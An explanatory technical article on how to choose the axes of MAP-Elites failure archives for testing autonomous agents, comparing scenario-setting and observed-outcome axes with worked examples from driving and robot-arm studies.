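# Scenario settings or observed behaviour: how to index an archive of agent failures

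## Failure archives and the two ways to index them

A failure archive is a grid of test situations that shows where an autonomous agent goes wrong. The agent may be a driving program, a robot arm that works beside a person, or any other system that chooses its actions step by step. A search program generates situations, runs them in a simulator, and sorts them into the grid's cells. Each cell keeps only the situation in which the agent did worst.

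Each axis of that grid can be something the tester controls, such as how sharply the road bends, or something measured after the agent has acted, such as whether another car hit it from behind. The choice of axes determines which failures are kept in separate cells and which overwrite one another. It also affects where the search goes next, because the search builds new situations from stored ones.

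### Why testers want more than the worst case

Testing an agent should turn up many failures, spread over a range of situations, rather than only the situation it handles worst. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020) explain why in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios in Shared Autonomy*. They tested a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick while the robot guesses which object the person wants and helps to reach it. The worst case is a user who keeps pushing the joystick the wrong way, which is easy to find but unlikely to happen. A designer would rather know how noisy the user's inputs can get before the help breaks down, or how far apart two bottles must stand for the robot to distinguish them.

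A long list of failures is not necessarily varied. Search programs derive new tests from old ones, so failures tend to come in families. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026), a study of driving tests, tracked collisions over 100 consecutive search steps. It reports that with AV-Fuzzer, an existing search tool, every family of collisions belonged to a single collision type. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that testers should stop trying to maximise the number of crashes, because varied faults are more useful for improving the agent and give some idea of the range of its wrong decisions. Calamita, Mendicini and colleagues (2026), in *From Admission to Retention*, similarly describe the aim as exposing the distinct ways in which a system fails.

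Deciding whether two failures are distinct is hard. *DreamTest* (2026), on testing trained agents by search, counts new failures and distinct failure behaviours separately, because a slightly altered input may just reproduce an old failure. In a driving example from *Dynasto* (2026), two runs in which another car cuts in can look like different failures in the raw data because their sideways offsets differ slightly. *Dynasto* therefore groups failures by the sequence of events in the run, such as lane changes and braking.

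### Scenarios, runs, scores and measures

A scenario is one complete test situation, defined by a list of numbers called the scenario parameters. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) use one task that has two parameters, the starting position and speed of a toy car in a valley. Their city-driving test in the simulator CARLA has 66, which cover the start and end of the route, the weather, the car's initial state and the positions of other vehicles.

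The simulator turns a scenario into a run, which is a step-by-step record of what the agent and everything around it did until the task ended or time ran out. Mazouni and colleagues test without randomness in the simulation, so each scenario gives exactly one run. When a simulation includes randomness, testers can repeat the scenario and average the results.

Each run gets a score, a single number that is higher the worse the agent did. A pass-or-fail result gives a search little guidance, because it cannot show that one passing run came closer to failure than another. Fontaine and Nikolaidis therefore use the time the robot needs to reach the right object as the score, up to a limit of ten seconds. An agent can also fail because the task is impossible, so Kang and colleagues count a failure only if a second, independently trained agent completes the same scenario.

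The last ingredient is a small set of measures, usually two, that determine the scenario's place in the grid. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (Nikolaidis, 2024) illustrates these ingredients with a kitchen robot that puts a pot back on the stove after its user has emptied it. In one scenario, the user forgets to empty the pot and the stove is far away. The arm stretches out with the pot full of boiling water, reaches its torque limits and drops it. The scenario parameters include the positions of the objects and the numbers that govern the simulated user. The measures are how rationally the user appears to behave and the distance from pot to stove. The scenario goes in the cell for low rationality and long distance, with a high score.

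### MAP-Elites, step by step

The standard way to fill such a grid is MAP-Elites. Mouret and Clune (2015) introduced it in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* to collect good designs, such as the fastest robot of each height and weight. Testers use it to collect bad performances instead. MAP-Elites is a quality-diversity method, meaning that it looks for many good solutions that differ along chosen axes. Mouret's web page *Quality Diversity Algorithms* lists Meta's search for adversarial prompts for Llama 3 and Google's AlphaEvolve among recent uses of such methods.

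Suppose the agent is a car that should keep to a lane four metres wide, and a scenario is a list of points that defines the shape of a road. The score is the car's greatest distance from the lane centre, so anything above two metres is a failure. Two axes divide the archive into nine cells. One is the radius of the tightest bend (under 20 metres, 20 to 40, or over 40), and the other is the number of turns (one or two, three or four, or five or more).

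1. The program draws three roads at random and the simulator drives the car along each. On road A, with two turns and a tightest radius of 50 metres, the car strays 0.4 metres. On road B, with four turns and a radius of 30 metres, it strays 1.1. Road C has three turns and a radius of 35 metres, and the car strays 0.9. B and C belong to the same cell, so C drops out.
2. The program picks a filled cell at random, say B's, and makes a copy of the road with a few points shifted. The new road D has four turns and a tightest radius of 18 metres.
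3. The simulator runs D. The car strays 2.3 metres, the first failure.
4. D's cell is empty, so D goes in. Had the cell been full, D would have needed a higher score than the occupant.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the budget runs out. A copy of D yields road E, with three turns, a radius of 17 metres and a score of 2.6, which pushes D out of its cell. A copy of A yields a road on which the car strays only 0.3 metres, and the program discards it.

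The scenario currently stored in a cell is called its elite. The first failure was derived from B, which was not itself a failure and was available to copy only because it was the worst road in its cell. In one of their experiments, Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of four elites and found that the lineages often passed through many regions of the grid. The method can also lose information. If the car left road D because it braked late, and road E because its camera lost the lane marking, then the archive has just lost its only evidence of late braking.

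Two numbers describe how full and how bad an archive is. Coverage is the share of cells that hold a scenario, here three out of nine, or 33 percent. The QD-score, which Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, use to compare search algorithms, is the sum of the elites' scores, with empty cells counting as zero:

QD-score = f(θ₁) + f(θ₂) + … + f(θ_M)

In this formula, M is the number of cells, θᵢ stands for the parameters of the elite in cell i, and f is the score. The example gives 0.4 + 1.1 + 2.6 = 4.1.

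Neither number is a count of failures. Only one of the three elites above is a failure, and a tester who wants to know how many cells contain failures has to count them separately. Both numbers also depend on the grid. An archive indexed by road shape has different cells from one indexed by collision type, so a higher QD-score in one of them is no evidence that its axes are better. Mouret and Clune point out that a cell may stay empty because nothing can fill it or because the search has not yet found something that does.

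### The test that sorts the axes

A setting axis is one whose value the tester can compute from the scenario parameters without running the agent, while the value of an outcome axis depends on what happened in the run. An outcome axis whose value comes from inside the agent, such as its beliefs or its neural network activity, is an internal-state axis. Mouret and Clune had already made a similar distinction between properties that can be read off a robot's design, such as height and weight, and those that can only be measured while the robot moves, such as energy use.

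| Axis | What the tester needs in order to compute it | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Road curvature | The points that define the road | Setting |
| Weather | The weather parameters | Setting |
| Human start position | The coordinates where the tester places the person | Setting |
| Distance between two objects | The coordinates of the objects | Setting |
| Collision type | How the vehicles met in the simulated crash | Outcome |
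| Time off the lane centre | The path the car drove | Outcome |
| Division of workload | A record of who did which part of the task | Outcome |
| Robot's belief in a wrong goal | The probabilities the robot assigned to each goal during the run | Internal state |
| Network activations | The numbers inside the agent's neural network as it runs | Internal state |

An outcome is not a setting axis, even when the setting strongly influences it. Fontaine, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Environments in Human-Robot Coordination*, generated kitchens for a cooking game and found that the layout greatly changed how human and robot shared the work, even with the same robot algorithm in every kitchen. But nobody could tell from the floor plan alone how they would share it. Outcomes also change with the agent, whereas a bend with a 20-metre radius has that radius whoever is driving.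 *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (2021) sorts simulated crashes into ten clusters, with names such as "Head On" and "Behind". It found that other cars cut off a driver that replayed a recorded path much more often than one that could react.

One archive can use both a scenario setting and an observed outcome. In *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues (2023) indexed an archive by a setting, the smallest distance between goal objects, and an outcome, the highest probability the robot gave to a wrong goal. For the same task, they indexed another archive by two outcomes, the length of the robot's path and the total waiting time. They also trained a neural network to predict such values before a run, which saves simulator time. Predicting an outcome doesn't make it a setting, because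 the network learns from earlier runs and the final archive uses values from real simulations.

Network activations are the newest entry in the table. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, tested robots whose neural networks turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Their search varied 25 numbers that set object positions, the camera, the light and some colours. To get the archive axes, they took activations from the last hidden layer before the network's action output, averaged them over four runs and compressed them to two dimensions. They recorded these activations at the start of each run, so the axes capture the network's initial response to the scene and nothing that happens later.

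The hardest case to sort is human "rationality" in the joystick study. Fontaine and Nikolaidis simulated a user who aims for five waypoints on a straight line to the goal, each pushed sideways by up to five centimetres. One of their axes, human variation, is the square root of the sum of the squared pushes. It can be calculated without a run, so it is a setting axis. They estimated rationality from how well the user's commands, at the start and at each waypoint, fitted a person heading straight for the goal from the robot hand's current position. The robot moves partly on its own, so its behaviour affects the estimate, and a different robot could give the same scripted user a different rationality. By the test, rationality is therefore an outcome axis, though it is close to a setting, and Fontaine and Nikolaidis treat low rationality and high variation as roughly equivalent when they interpret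 their archives. If a tester instead gives the simulated person a rationality value as a parameter, that value is a setting.

Quality-diversity researchers often call every measure a "behaviour characteristic", even when it describes the scenario's settings, such as the distance between two bottles that never move. Software testers make the distinction more clearly. In *DeepHyperion*, Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues (2021) separate structural features of the input from behavioural features observed as the system responds to it. For a self-driving car, the structural features include the tightest radius and the number of turns, and the behavioural features are the car's average distance from the lane centre and the variation in its steering. The researchers ran the same search with different pairs of these features, and the purely behavioural pair did best at finding cells with failures.

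### When two failures have different causes

Two failures are causally distinct when they come from different underlying faults, so that repairing one fault leaves the other failure in place. The definition relies on repair because failures that look different can share a fault, as two did in the joystick study. In one, the user's inputs were very noisy and the robot settled on the wrong bottle. In the other, the user steered almost perfectly, but one bottle stood closely behind the other and the robot stopped at the nearer one. These failures are far apart on the human-variation axis, but both involved a term in the robot's cost function that lowered the cost near any object and so made the robot overconfident about whichever object it was approaching. When Fontaine and Nikolaidis removed that term, the robot reached the right bottle in both cases.

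Failures with different causes can also look the same. Nikolaidis describes three scenarios from a task shared by a human and a robot, all of which cause delay. In the first, the person moves too fast for the robot to predict their goal, and both head for the same object. In the second, the robot predicts the goal correctly, but the layout drives its arm towards its joint limits and it has to plan again. In the third, the two work on different objects until both need the same one, which leads to a long wait. A better goal predictor might fix the first problem but would not help with the joint limits. An archive indexed only by lost time could put all three scenarios in one cell.

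Repair is a demanding test of whether failures share a cause, and it works best when the fix is narrow, like deleting one term from a cost function. Retraining a whole neural network may remove a dozen unrelated failures, so the fact that they disappear together is weak evidence of a shared cause. A failure may also need two conditions at once. In the joystick study, the robot stayed stuck partly because the simulated user pushed only gently near a waypoint. At full force, the user could pull it free.

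Anyone who builds a failure archive therefore faces two questions about its axes. The first is which kind of axis better separates failures with different causes, while splitting one cause across cells or merging several causes in one cell as little as possible. The second is which kind better guides the search towards failures it would otherwise miss. The answers may differ, and a tester need not use the same grid for both jobs. In experiments with simulated robots in mazes, for example, Pugh, Soros and Stanley steered some searches by where the robot ended up, some by which way it mostly faced during each fifth of the run, and some by both, but scored all of them on the grid of facing directions.

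## What theory says each kind of axis can separate

By information theory, scenario settings seem the better index when the simulator has no randomness and the agent stays the same, because they then determine everything that happens in the run. Rerunning the simulation with the same settings recovers the collision type, the car's path or the robot's beliefs. The settings often can't be recovered from a record of behaviour, because different scenarios can produce the same record, as when a car drives the same path at noon and at dusk.

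The argument can be made exact with entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If a quantity takes its possible values with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Three equally likely causes have an entropy of log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. The conditional entropy H(cause | x) is the uncertainty about the cause that remains, on average, for someone who knows x. For a scenario S and the run R that it produces,

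H(cause | S) = H(cause | S, R) ≤ H(cause | R)

The first two terms are equal because the scenario determines the run, so the run adds no information once the scenario is known. The inequality holds because extra knowledge never raises uncertainty on average. The scenario's full parameter list therefore carries at least as much information about the cause as the run does. It also carries at least as much as anything read from inside the agent, since the scenario determines the network activations too.

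### Why the inequality does not settle the choice

The inequality compares complete lists, but an archive keeps only two or three axes. An archive that used two of the 66 parameters in Kang and colleagues' city-driving test would ignore the other 64, whereas a single outcome, such as collision type, can depend on all 66. With so few axes, either settings or outcomes may carry more information about the cause.

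Entropy also doesn't measure how hard information is to extract. Information counts as present if any calculation could extract it, and here that may require running the simulation. The coordinates of a pot and a stove determine whether a robot arm will reach its torque limits, but few people could tell this from the coordinates, whereas a record of the torques shows it directly.

Randomness in the simulator removes the guarantee. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road in half of the repeats of one scenario. In some repeats the car fails to detect the pedestrian, and in others it brakes for a shadow and the car behind hits it. Every repeat has the same settings, so no setting axis can separate the two faults, but the type of crash can. A tester could restore the inequality by treating the simulator's random seed, the number that starts its random generator, as a scenario parameter. But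 the seed would be useless as an axis, because neighbouring seeds produce unrelated runs.

Averaging the measures over repeated runs gives the scenario a stable place in the grid, but it can hide differences between the runs. If the car leaves the lane two metres to the left in half of the runs and two metres to the right in the other half, its average displacement is zero.

### Scoring an archive for merging and splitting

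Two scores, which researchers also use to compare clusters with known classes, measure how well a set of cells matches a set of causes:

homogeneity = 1 − H(cause | cell) / H(cause)

completeness = 1 − H(cell | cause) / H(cell)

Homogeneity is 1 if every cell contains failures from only one cause. It falls when cells mix failures from different causes, and is 0 if knowing the cell gives no information about the cause. Completeness is 1 if all failures with the same cause share a cell. It falls when the grid splits failures with the same cause across cells, and is 0 if knowing the cause gives no information about the cell.

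Either score can be misleading on its own. A grid fine enough to give every failure its own cell has a homogeneity of 1, and a grid with a single cell does well on the other score because it never splits anything. Computing the scores also requires the log of all failures found during the search, because the finished archive holds only one elite per cell, which would make homogeneity 1 for any choice of axes.

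### Twelve failures with three causes

Suppose a search finds twelve failures of a driving agent, and engineers trace them to three faults, each of which caused four. Fault A makes the agent brake late in fog. Fault B makes the steering saturate, meaning the agent needs more steering than it can apply. Fault C makes the agent fail to notice cars that cut in.

| Cause | Curve and weather | How the runs ended |
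|---|---|---|
| A, brakes late in fog | Two gentle curves and two sharp ones, all in fog | Four rear-end crashes |
| B, steering saturates | Four sharp curves, two in fog and two in clear weather | One lane departure and one side collision in each weather |
| C, misses cars cutting in | Four gentle curves in clear weather | Two rear-end crashes and two side collisions |

An archive indexed by curvature and fog has four cells, and only the one for sharp curves in fog mixes causes. That cell holds a third of all the failures, two from A and two from B, which leaves one bit of uncertainty about the cause. H(cause | cell) is therefore 0.333, and homogeneity is 1 − 0.333/1.585, or 0.79. A and B each split evenly over two cells (one bit each) while C stays in one, so H(cell | cause) averages 0.667. The cells hold two, four, two and four failures, so H(cell) is 1.918 and completeness is 1 − 0.667/1.918,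 or 0.65.

Collision type does worse here. (The label is loose, since a lane departure need not involve a collision.) The six rear-end crashes include four failures from A and two from C, and the four side collisions include two from B and two from C. Only the lane departures all share one cause. H(cause | cell) rises to 0.792, exactly half of the original uncertainty, so homogeneity is 0.50. Completeness is 1 − 0.667/1.459, or 0.54.

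Using all three axes together puts the twelve failures in eight cells, each containing failures from only one cause. However, an engineer would have to open eight cells to find three faults. Uncertainty about the cell given the cause has doubled from 0.667 to 1.333 bits, but completeness is 0.54 again because H(cell) has also doubled.

| Axes | Filled cells | Homogeneity | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
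| Curvature and fog | 4 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Outcome type | 3 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Curvature, fog and outcome type | 8 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Curvature and time of day | 4 | 0.42 | 0.33 |

Settings score well here only because the two chosen happen to be part of what triggers the faults, fog for A and sharp curves for B. The last row replaces fog with time of day and assumes that failures with the same cause and curvature split evenly between day and night. Every cell then contains one failure from A and two from another cause, and both scores drop below those of outcome type. Curvature alone would have given the same homogeneity, 0.42, and a higher completeness, 0.67, so adding time of day spreads each cause over more cells without helping to separate the causes.

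Changing one axis reversed the ranking, so neither kind of axis separates better in general. A setting axis separates well when it names a condition that triggers a fault. An outcome axis separates well when the fault affects the run in a way that other faults don't. Late braking doesn't meet this condition if other faults also end in rear-end crashes. A tester who already suspects the trigger has good reason to choose settings, but one who doesn't is mostly guessing when picking two settings out of 66.

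### Which causes can vanish

The archive is certain to keep a cause that the search has found if that cause has at least one cell to itself. With curvature and fog as axes, each of the three causes has one: gentle curves in fog for A, sharp curves in clear weather for B, and gentle curves in clear weather for C. The archive therefore keeps all three whichever failure occupies the mixed cell, which is a better result than one might expect from a homogeneity of 0.79.

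If the archive is indexed by outcome type, only B is certain to appear in it, because only B produces lane departures. A, late braking in fog, is lost if one rear-end crash from C scores higher than all four from A. C is lost if A has the highest score in the rear-end cell and B has the highest in the side-collision cell. If the archive is indexed by time of day, none of the causes is certain to appear. A has one failure in each of the four cells, and if each has the highest score in its cell, the finished archive contains four failures with the same cause.

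The score determines which cause stays in the archive. If the score is impact speed, a fault that causes fast crashes will displace one that causes slow crashes wherever the two share a cell, even if the slow crashes are more common on real roads. Storing several scenarios per cell would reduce such losses. Fontaine and Nikolaidis mention Deep-Grid, a variant of MAP-Elites that does this, but as a way to cope with random simulators.

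### Aiming at an empty cell

The second use of the axes is to guide the search, and setting axes have a practical advantage here. A tester who sees that the cell for sharp curves in fog is empty can write a scenario that belongs there and run it. A program can also generate thousands of roads, compute their curvature before running any simulation, and then simulate only those that fall in neglected cells. It can often identify impossible cells too. In the joystick study, for example, the bottles could not overlap and stood within an area of 25 by 20 centimetres, so no two could be more than 32 centimetres apart.

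Nobody can write down a scenario that is certain to end in a side collision. *Selection-Expansion* (Chenu, Perrin-Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) describes a search that works around this problem. It stores each list of parameters with the outcome it produced, picks a stored outcome near unexplored outcomes, and slightly changes the parameters that produced it. The method assumes that similar parameters give similar outcomes. If they don't, the parent's outcome is a poor guide to the modified copy's.

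They tested this with two searches, which looked for robot controllers rather than test scenarios. Goal exploration draws a random target outcome and changes the controller whose outcome came closest. Novelty search gives priority to controllers whose outcomes are far from those seen before. In the first task, a robot arm threw a ball, and the outcome was the point where the ball landed. Small changes to the controller moved that point only a little, and goal exploration filled the grid faster than novelty search. Goal exploration levelled off at about 60 percent of the cells because the arm could not reach the rest.

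In the second task, a robot that could not sense walls moved through a maze for 50 steps. The further a controller got through the maze, the further its altered copies ended up from where it did, because a small change could leave the robot stuck behind the first wall. Goal exploration usually failed to reach the end, while novelty search covered the whole maze after about 2,500 rounds. Both did better than random search. Chenu and colleagues suggest that if the link between parameters and outcomes had large enough breaks, small changes would work no better than random draws. Driving tests can have such breaks. If another car cuts in a tenth of a second later, a side collision may become a near miss.

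The cells above the 60 percent ceiling were ones that nothing could fill, which would be good news if they stood for dangerous crashes. A proof in *TopoExplore* (2026), a paper on exploration methods, shows what it would take to tell such cells from those that the search has merely not reached yet. Suppose that as long as reachable cells remain empty, every step of the search has at least a probability p₀ of filling a new one, whatever happened before. Then the probability of waiting more than m steps for the next discovery is at most

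(1 − p₀)^m

If p₀ is 1 percent, the probability of waiting more than 500 steps is below 0.7 percent, so a wait that long would be strong evidence that nothing reachable is left. For an outcome axis, however, the tester rarely knows p₀, because it depends on how the agent responds to scenarios that nobody has run.

### Why random scenarios crowd the middle of an axis

Knowing how to compute an axis does not guarantee that a simple search will cover it. Random scenarios can crowd into a narrow part of a setting axis, an effect that researchers call distortion. The human-variation axis of the joystick study makes a good example, because the whole calculation fits in a few lines. A scenario has five sideways disturbances, d₁ to d₅, each drawn uniformly between −0.05 and 0.05 metres, and the axis is their combined length:

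L = √(d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + d₄² + d₅²)

The smallest possible value is 0. The largest is 0.05 × √5, or about 0.112, when every disturbance is at its limit. Let a stand for that limit, 0.05. The square of one disturbance has a mean of a²/3 and a variance of a⁴/5 − a⁴/9 = 4a⁴/45. For the sum of five squares, these figures give

mean μ = 5a²/3 ≈ 0.00417

variance v = 5 × 4a⁴/45 ≈ 0.00000278

The square root of μ is 0.0645. The average length is slightly lower, because the square-root curve bends downwards, and a standard approximation gives both the average and the spread:

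average of L ≈ √μ − v/(8μ^1.5) ≈ 0.063

standard deviation of L ≈ √v/(2√μ) ≈ 0.013

Most random scenarios therefore fall within about 0.013 of 0.063, although the axis runs from 0 to 0.112, and almost none fall near either end. A length in the lowest tenth of the range requires all five disturbances to be close to zero. The probability of this is the volume of a five-dimensional ball of radius 0.0112 divided by the volume of a five-dimensional cube of side 0.1, or about one in 11,000. A length in the highest tenth requires all five to be close to their limits, which happens in about three random scenarios in 10,000. Fontaine and Nikolaidis encountered this distortion when they used random sampling on the same axis.

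More parameters make it worse. With 20 disturbances, the range of the length doubles to 0.224, while the standard deviation stays at about 0.013. Nikolaidis gives the same warning about the average distance between objects in a room. If a program places the objects at random, that distance is nearly always close to its expected value, and scenes with the objects packed together or spread as far apart as possible almost never occur.

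On a setting axis, the tester can correct the distortion. The program can draw a target length and a random direction, scale the five disturbances to match, and start again if any of them exceeds its limit. The tester has no such shortcut on an outcome axis, where the distortion is also likely to be severe. A competent driving agent handles nearly every random scenario without a crash, so most random tests fall in the cells for safe driving.

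### How stored scenarios carry a search to the ends

MAP-Elites reduces distortion on both kinds of axis because it picks each parent from the filled cells with equal probability. It therefore copies a rare scenario at the edge of the grid as often as a common one in the middle, and some of the rare scenario's copies land further out.

*Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms* (2023) studies this process in a simple case where a solution is a row of n switches and the axis is the number of switches that are on. With 100 switches, about 8 percent of random rows have exactly 50 on, while only one row in 2¹⁰⁰ has them all on. A search that copies stored rows and flips a few switches can reach that row step by step. The paper proves upper limits on the expected time to fill every cell, based on the worst-case chance of a jump from a filled cell to an empty neighbour. Wide cells make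 that jump less likely, because if each cell covers k different counts, the stored row may be k flips away from the next cell, and the chance of making those flips at once shrinks roughly as 1/n^k.

A search can fill every cell of the grid without finding the worst scenario in each. In the same analysis, the middle cell contains an enormous number of rows, and finding the best of them can take exponential time if the score is misleading. However, *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (2024) proves that MAP-Elites has an advantage over a comparable evolutionary search without a grid on two classes of problems. Solutions in one cell serve as stepping stones to good solutions in another, which a search confined to that other cell might never find.

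Both papers use the number of switches that are on as their axis. This is a setting axis, because computing it doesn't require running an agent. The proofs depend on knowing how a small change moves a solution across the grid. We don't know this for collision type, so the proofs support guidance by settings more directly than guidance by outcomes.

### What splitting and merging cost the search

Splitting and merging affect guidance as well as separation, but for guidance the test is whether two scenarios have the same prospects. Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, define a solution's prospects as the probability that its descendants will reach each possible score after a given number of random changes. The search explores the same possibilities twice if an axis separates two solutions with the same prospects, and may miss the more promising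 solution if the axis merges two with different prospects.

They measured both problems with a novelty search that had two million tests to move a point from one corner of a 100-by-100 grid to the opposite corner. When the behaviour measure also included the positions of two irrelevant points, the search failed in 21 of 70 runs, and with three irrelevant points it failed in 29. With only the relevant point, it needed 63,440 tests on average. The grid was symmetrical about the diagonal from start to goal, so the researchers next treated mirror-image positions as the same behaviour, and the average fell to 27,427. Folding the grid along the other diagonal gave the same number of distinct behaviours, but it merged positions with very different prospects of reaching the goal, and only 6 of the 70 runs succeeded.

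Time of day in the driving example is an irrelevant feature of this kind. It would require the search to run extra tests, in addition to splitting the causes. The experiment used novelty search on an artificial problem, so its figures should not be applied to MAP-Elites in a driving simulator, but the reasoning does not depend on that algorithm or problem.

Kistemaker and Whiteson also varied the width of the cells. When a mutation could move the point by at most three squares in each direction, performance dropped sharply as the cells grew from two squares wide to five. With steps of up to six squares, it dropped as the cells grew from five squares wide to ten. When a cell is much wider than the steps, the search wanders at random inside it and rarely leaves. A tester using setting axes can calculate how far a typical mutation moves a scenario and choose the cell width to suit, but a tester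 using outcome axes has to estimate that distance from trial runs.

One of their results counts against using only the end of a run as an axis. In a star-shaped maze, a search guided by the robot's final position needed substantially more tests than one guided by eight positions along the way, although in another maze the final position alone worked better. The researchers suspect the star maze's narrow corridors caused this, because many robots got stuck there and controllers with different prospects ended up in nearly the same place. Crash labels may hide differences in the same way, since two cars can reach the same kind of collision by very different routes.

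### Does novelty search cover outcomes evenly?

The most direct theoretical case for outcome axes comes from novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley developed before MAP-Elites. It ignores the score and favours any solution x whose behaviour b(x) is far from the behaviours b(x₁) to b(x_k) of its k nearest neighbours, both in the current population and in an archive of earlier solutions:

novelty(x) = (1/k) × [dist(b(x), b(x₁)) + … + dist(b(x), b(x_k))]

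Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019), in *Novelty search*, argue that in the long run this process behaves like uniform random sampling of the behaviour space. This would help testing, because nobody can sample outcomes directly. Rare kinds of behaviour would turn up as often as common ones, and distortion would disappear.

The result is a model that the three researchers checked against a classic novelty-search experiment, and later papers disagree about how firmly it is established. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues, 2020) says novelty search has been shown to tend towards uniform sampling, whereas *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* calls the same claim a hypothesis. The claim concerns the long run and does not guarantee uniform sampling within a test budget of a few thousand simulations. It can also apply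 only to behaviour the agent can produce.

*Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search* (Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux, 2022) identifies other conditions, using a toy problem in which the possible behaviours lie along a spiral. Without an archive, novelty search covered the whole spiral only if mutations moved solutions evenly along the curve and the program also measured distance along the curve. With uneven mutations or straight-line distances, the search drifted to the outer turns. A large archive corrected both biases, because once the outer turns were crowded, the centre became novel again and the search returned to it. Archives of 50, 100 and 200 solutions were too small, and consistent success required more than 1,000.

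A search that draws parents from the cells of a grid, as MAP-Elites does, progressed too slowly on the spiral to cover it in the time allowed. To go back towards the centre, it had to pick one particular cell, which seldom happened. Salehi and colleagues note that this may be peculiar to the spiral, where only one path connects any two points. In a space with more dimensions, the search has many possible routes. The evidence is thus too thin to rule out that MAP-Elites covers a space evenly, but the theory of novelty search does not establish that it does.

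In *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge*, Wiegand (2020) instead describes novelty search as improving the archive as a whole, by spreading the stored points over the space while keeping them a minimum distance apart. In experiments with an unbounded five-dimensional space, the search kept adding points between existing ones but stopped reaching new regions within 500 rounds, for every population size tested. Drawing parents from the archive delayed this. These findings may conflict less with the uniform-sampling result than they seem to, since uniform sampling has no clear meaning in an unbounded space. Even so, an archive can keep growing after the search has stopped exploring new regions.

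Even perfectly uniform coverage would be only as useful as the axes. In the driving example, a search that produced equal numbers of rear-end crashes, side collisions and lane departures would still mix A with C in one cell and B with C in another. Doncieux and colleagues give a more extreme example of a robot in a maze. Its final position shows something about how well it can navigate, but its final orientation does not, because a robot that spins on the spot can end up facing any direction without exploring the maze. A crash archive indexed by the car's final heading would have a similar weakness, because one fault that makes the car spin could fill every cell.

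## Search experiments with archives of scenario settings

A failure archive indexed by settings shows the conditions under which an agent fails. A designer can look up a planned situation and see whether the search found a failure there.

### A safe distance for a robot arm

In Nikolaidis's example from the joystick task, one axis of the archive is human variation (the noise in the user's input) and the other is the mean distance between the objects. A failure is a time-out, meaning the robot did not reach the right object within the time limit.

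When the objects are more than a certain distance apart, the archive contains no time-outs, even with the noisiest input. According to Nikolaidis, the robot can then tell which object the user wants however badly they steer. At shorter distances, the search found arrangements in which the robot fails even though the user steers almost perfectly. A designer would conclude that enough space between the objects makes the robot reliable, while careful steering alone does not. Fontaine and Nikolaidis removed the failures that occurred despite near-perfect steering by changing the robot's cost function. They also tried other axes on this task.

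The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weaker. Each cell holds the worst scenario that the search found, so a cell with a time-out proves that at least one scenario under those conditions fails, although most of the others may work. A cell without a time-out means that the search found no failure there, which is good evidence of safety only if the search was thorough.

Bhatt and colleagues found that the choice of search method affects the resulting map. Their version of the task defines a scenario by nine numbers: the coordinates of two objects and the five disturbances. They ran five methods for 10,000 simulations each. Three were random sampling, MAP-Elites and CMA-MAE, a related method that learns which changes to the parameters improve the archive. The other two used a neural network to predict the results of scenarios before simulating them, and both reached higher QD-scores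 than the first three.

The two methods with a neural network also found failures that combined a nearly perfect user with a large distance between the objects. MAP-Elites found none in that part of the archive, so a designer who had only its archive would have set the safe distance for careful users too low. A better search might also change Nikolaidis's threshold. However, the methods with a network needed more time to catch up with the others. A joystick run takes only a few seconds to simulate, so training and using the network took longer than the simulations it saved.

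### The same roads in several simulators

The coordinates of a setting-indexed map don't depend on the simulator. Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, used this property to study whether failures in one driving simulator predict failures in another. A digital twin, which is a faithful software copy of a particular car, can take up to five years to build, so many testers use cheaper general-purpose simulators. The researchers tested whether two of these, which they call digital siblings, could together substitute for a twin.

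The agents were three neural networks that steer a car from camera images. Each had two versions, one trained on ordinary simulator images and one on images that another network had altered to look like photographs. DeepHyperion, the MAP-Elites tool by Zohdinasab and colleagues, searched for difficult roads in two simulators with different physics engines, BeamNG and Udacity. Its archive's axes were the number of bends and the curvature of the road. The searches produced 10,260 roads in total.

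Biagiola and colleagues then ran each simulator's roads in the other simulator, so that both maps contained the same roads in the same cells. Instead of keeping one elite per cell, they kept every road and recorded the share on which the car left its lane. They combined the two maps by multiplying the shares:

combined failure share = share in BeamNG × share in Udacity

The product is high only if both simulators show many failures. For example, roads with three bends and a maximum curvature of 0.25 caused failures in Udacity but none in BeamNG, so the combined share was zero. Roads with one bend and a maximum curvature of 0.23 always caused failures in both, so the combined share was one.

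To check these predictions, the researchers ran all the roads again on a digital twin of a real 1:16-scale electric car. The twin had no failures on the three-bend roads and failed on half of the one-bend roads. The table gives the correlation, over all cells, between each map's failure shares and the twin's.

| Steering network | Training images | BeamNG | Udacity | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
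| Dave-2 | Simulated | 0.650 | 0.583 | 0.710 |
| Chauffeur | Simulated | 0.733 | 0.588 | 0.700 |
| Epoch | Simulated | 0.561 | 0.428 | 0.571 |
| Dave-2 | Photo-like | 0.391 | 0.377 | 0.457 |
| Chauffeur | Photo-like | 0.417 | 0.337 | 0.422 |
| Epoch | Photo-like | 0.469 | 0.521 | 0.450 |

The case for using two simulators is mixed. The combined map had the highest correlation in four of the six cases, though sometimes by very little. With photo-like images, even the combined map accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between cells. When the researchers instead predicted the twin's failures from how far the car strayed from the lane centre, BeamNG alone correlated better with the twin than the combination did in all six cases.

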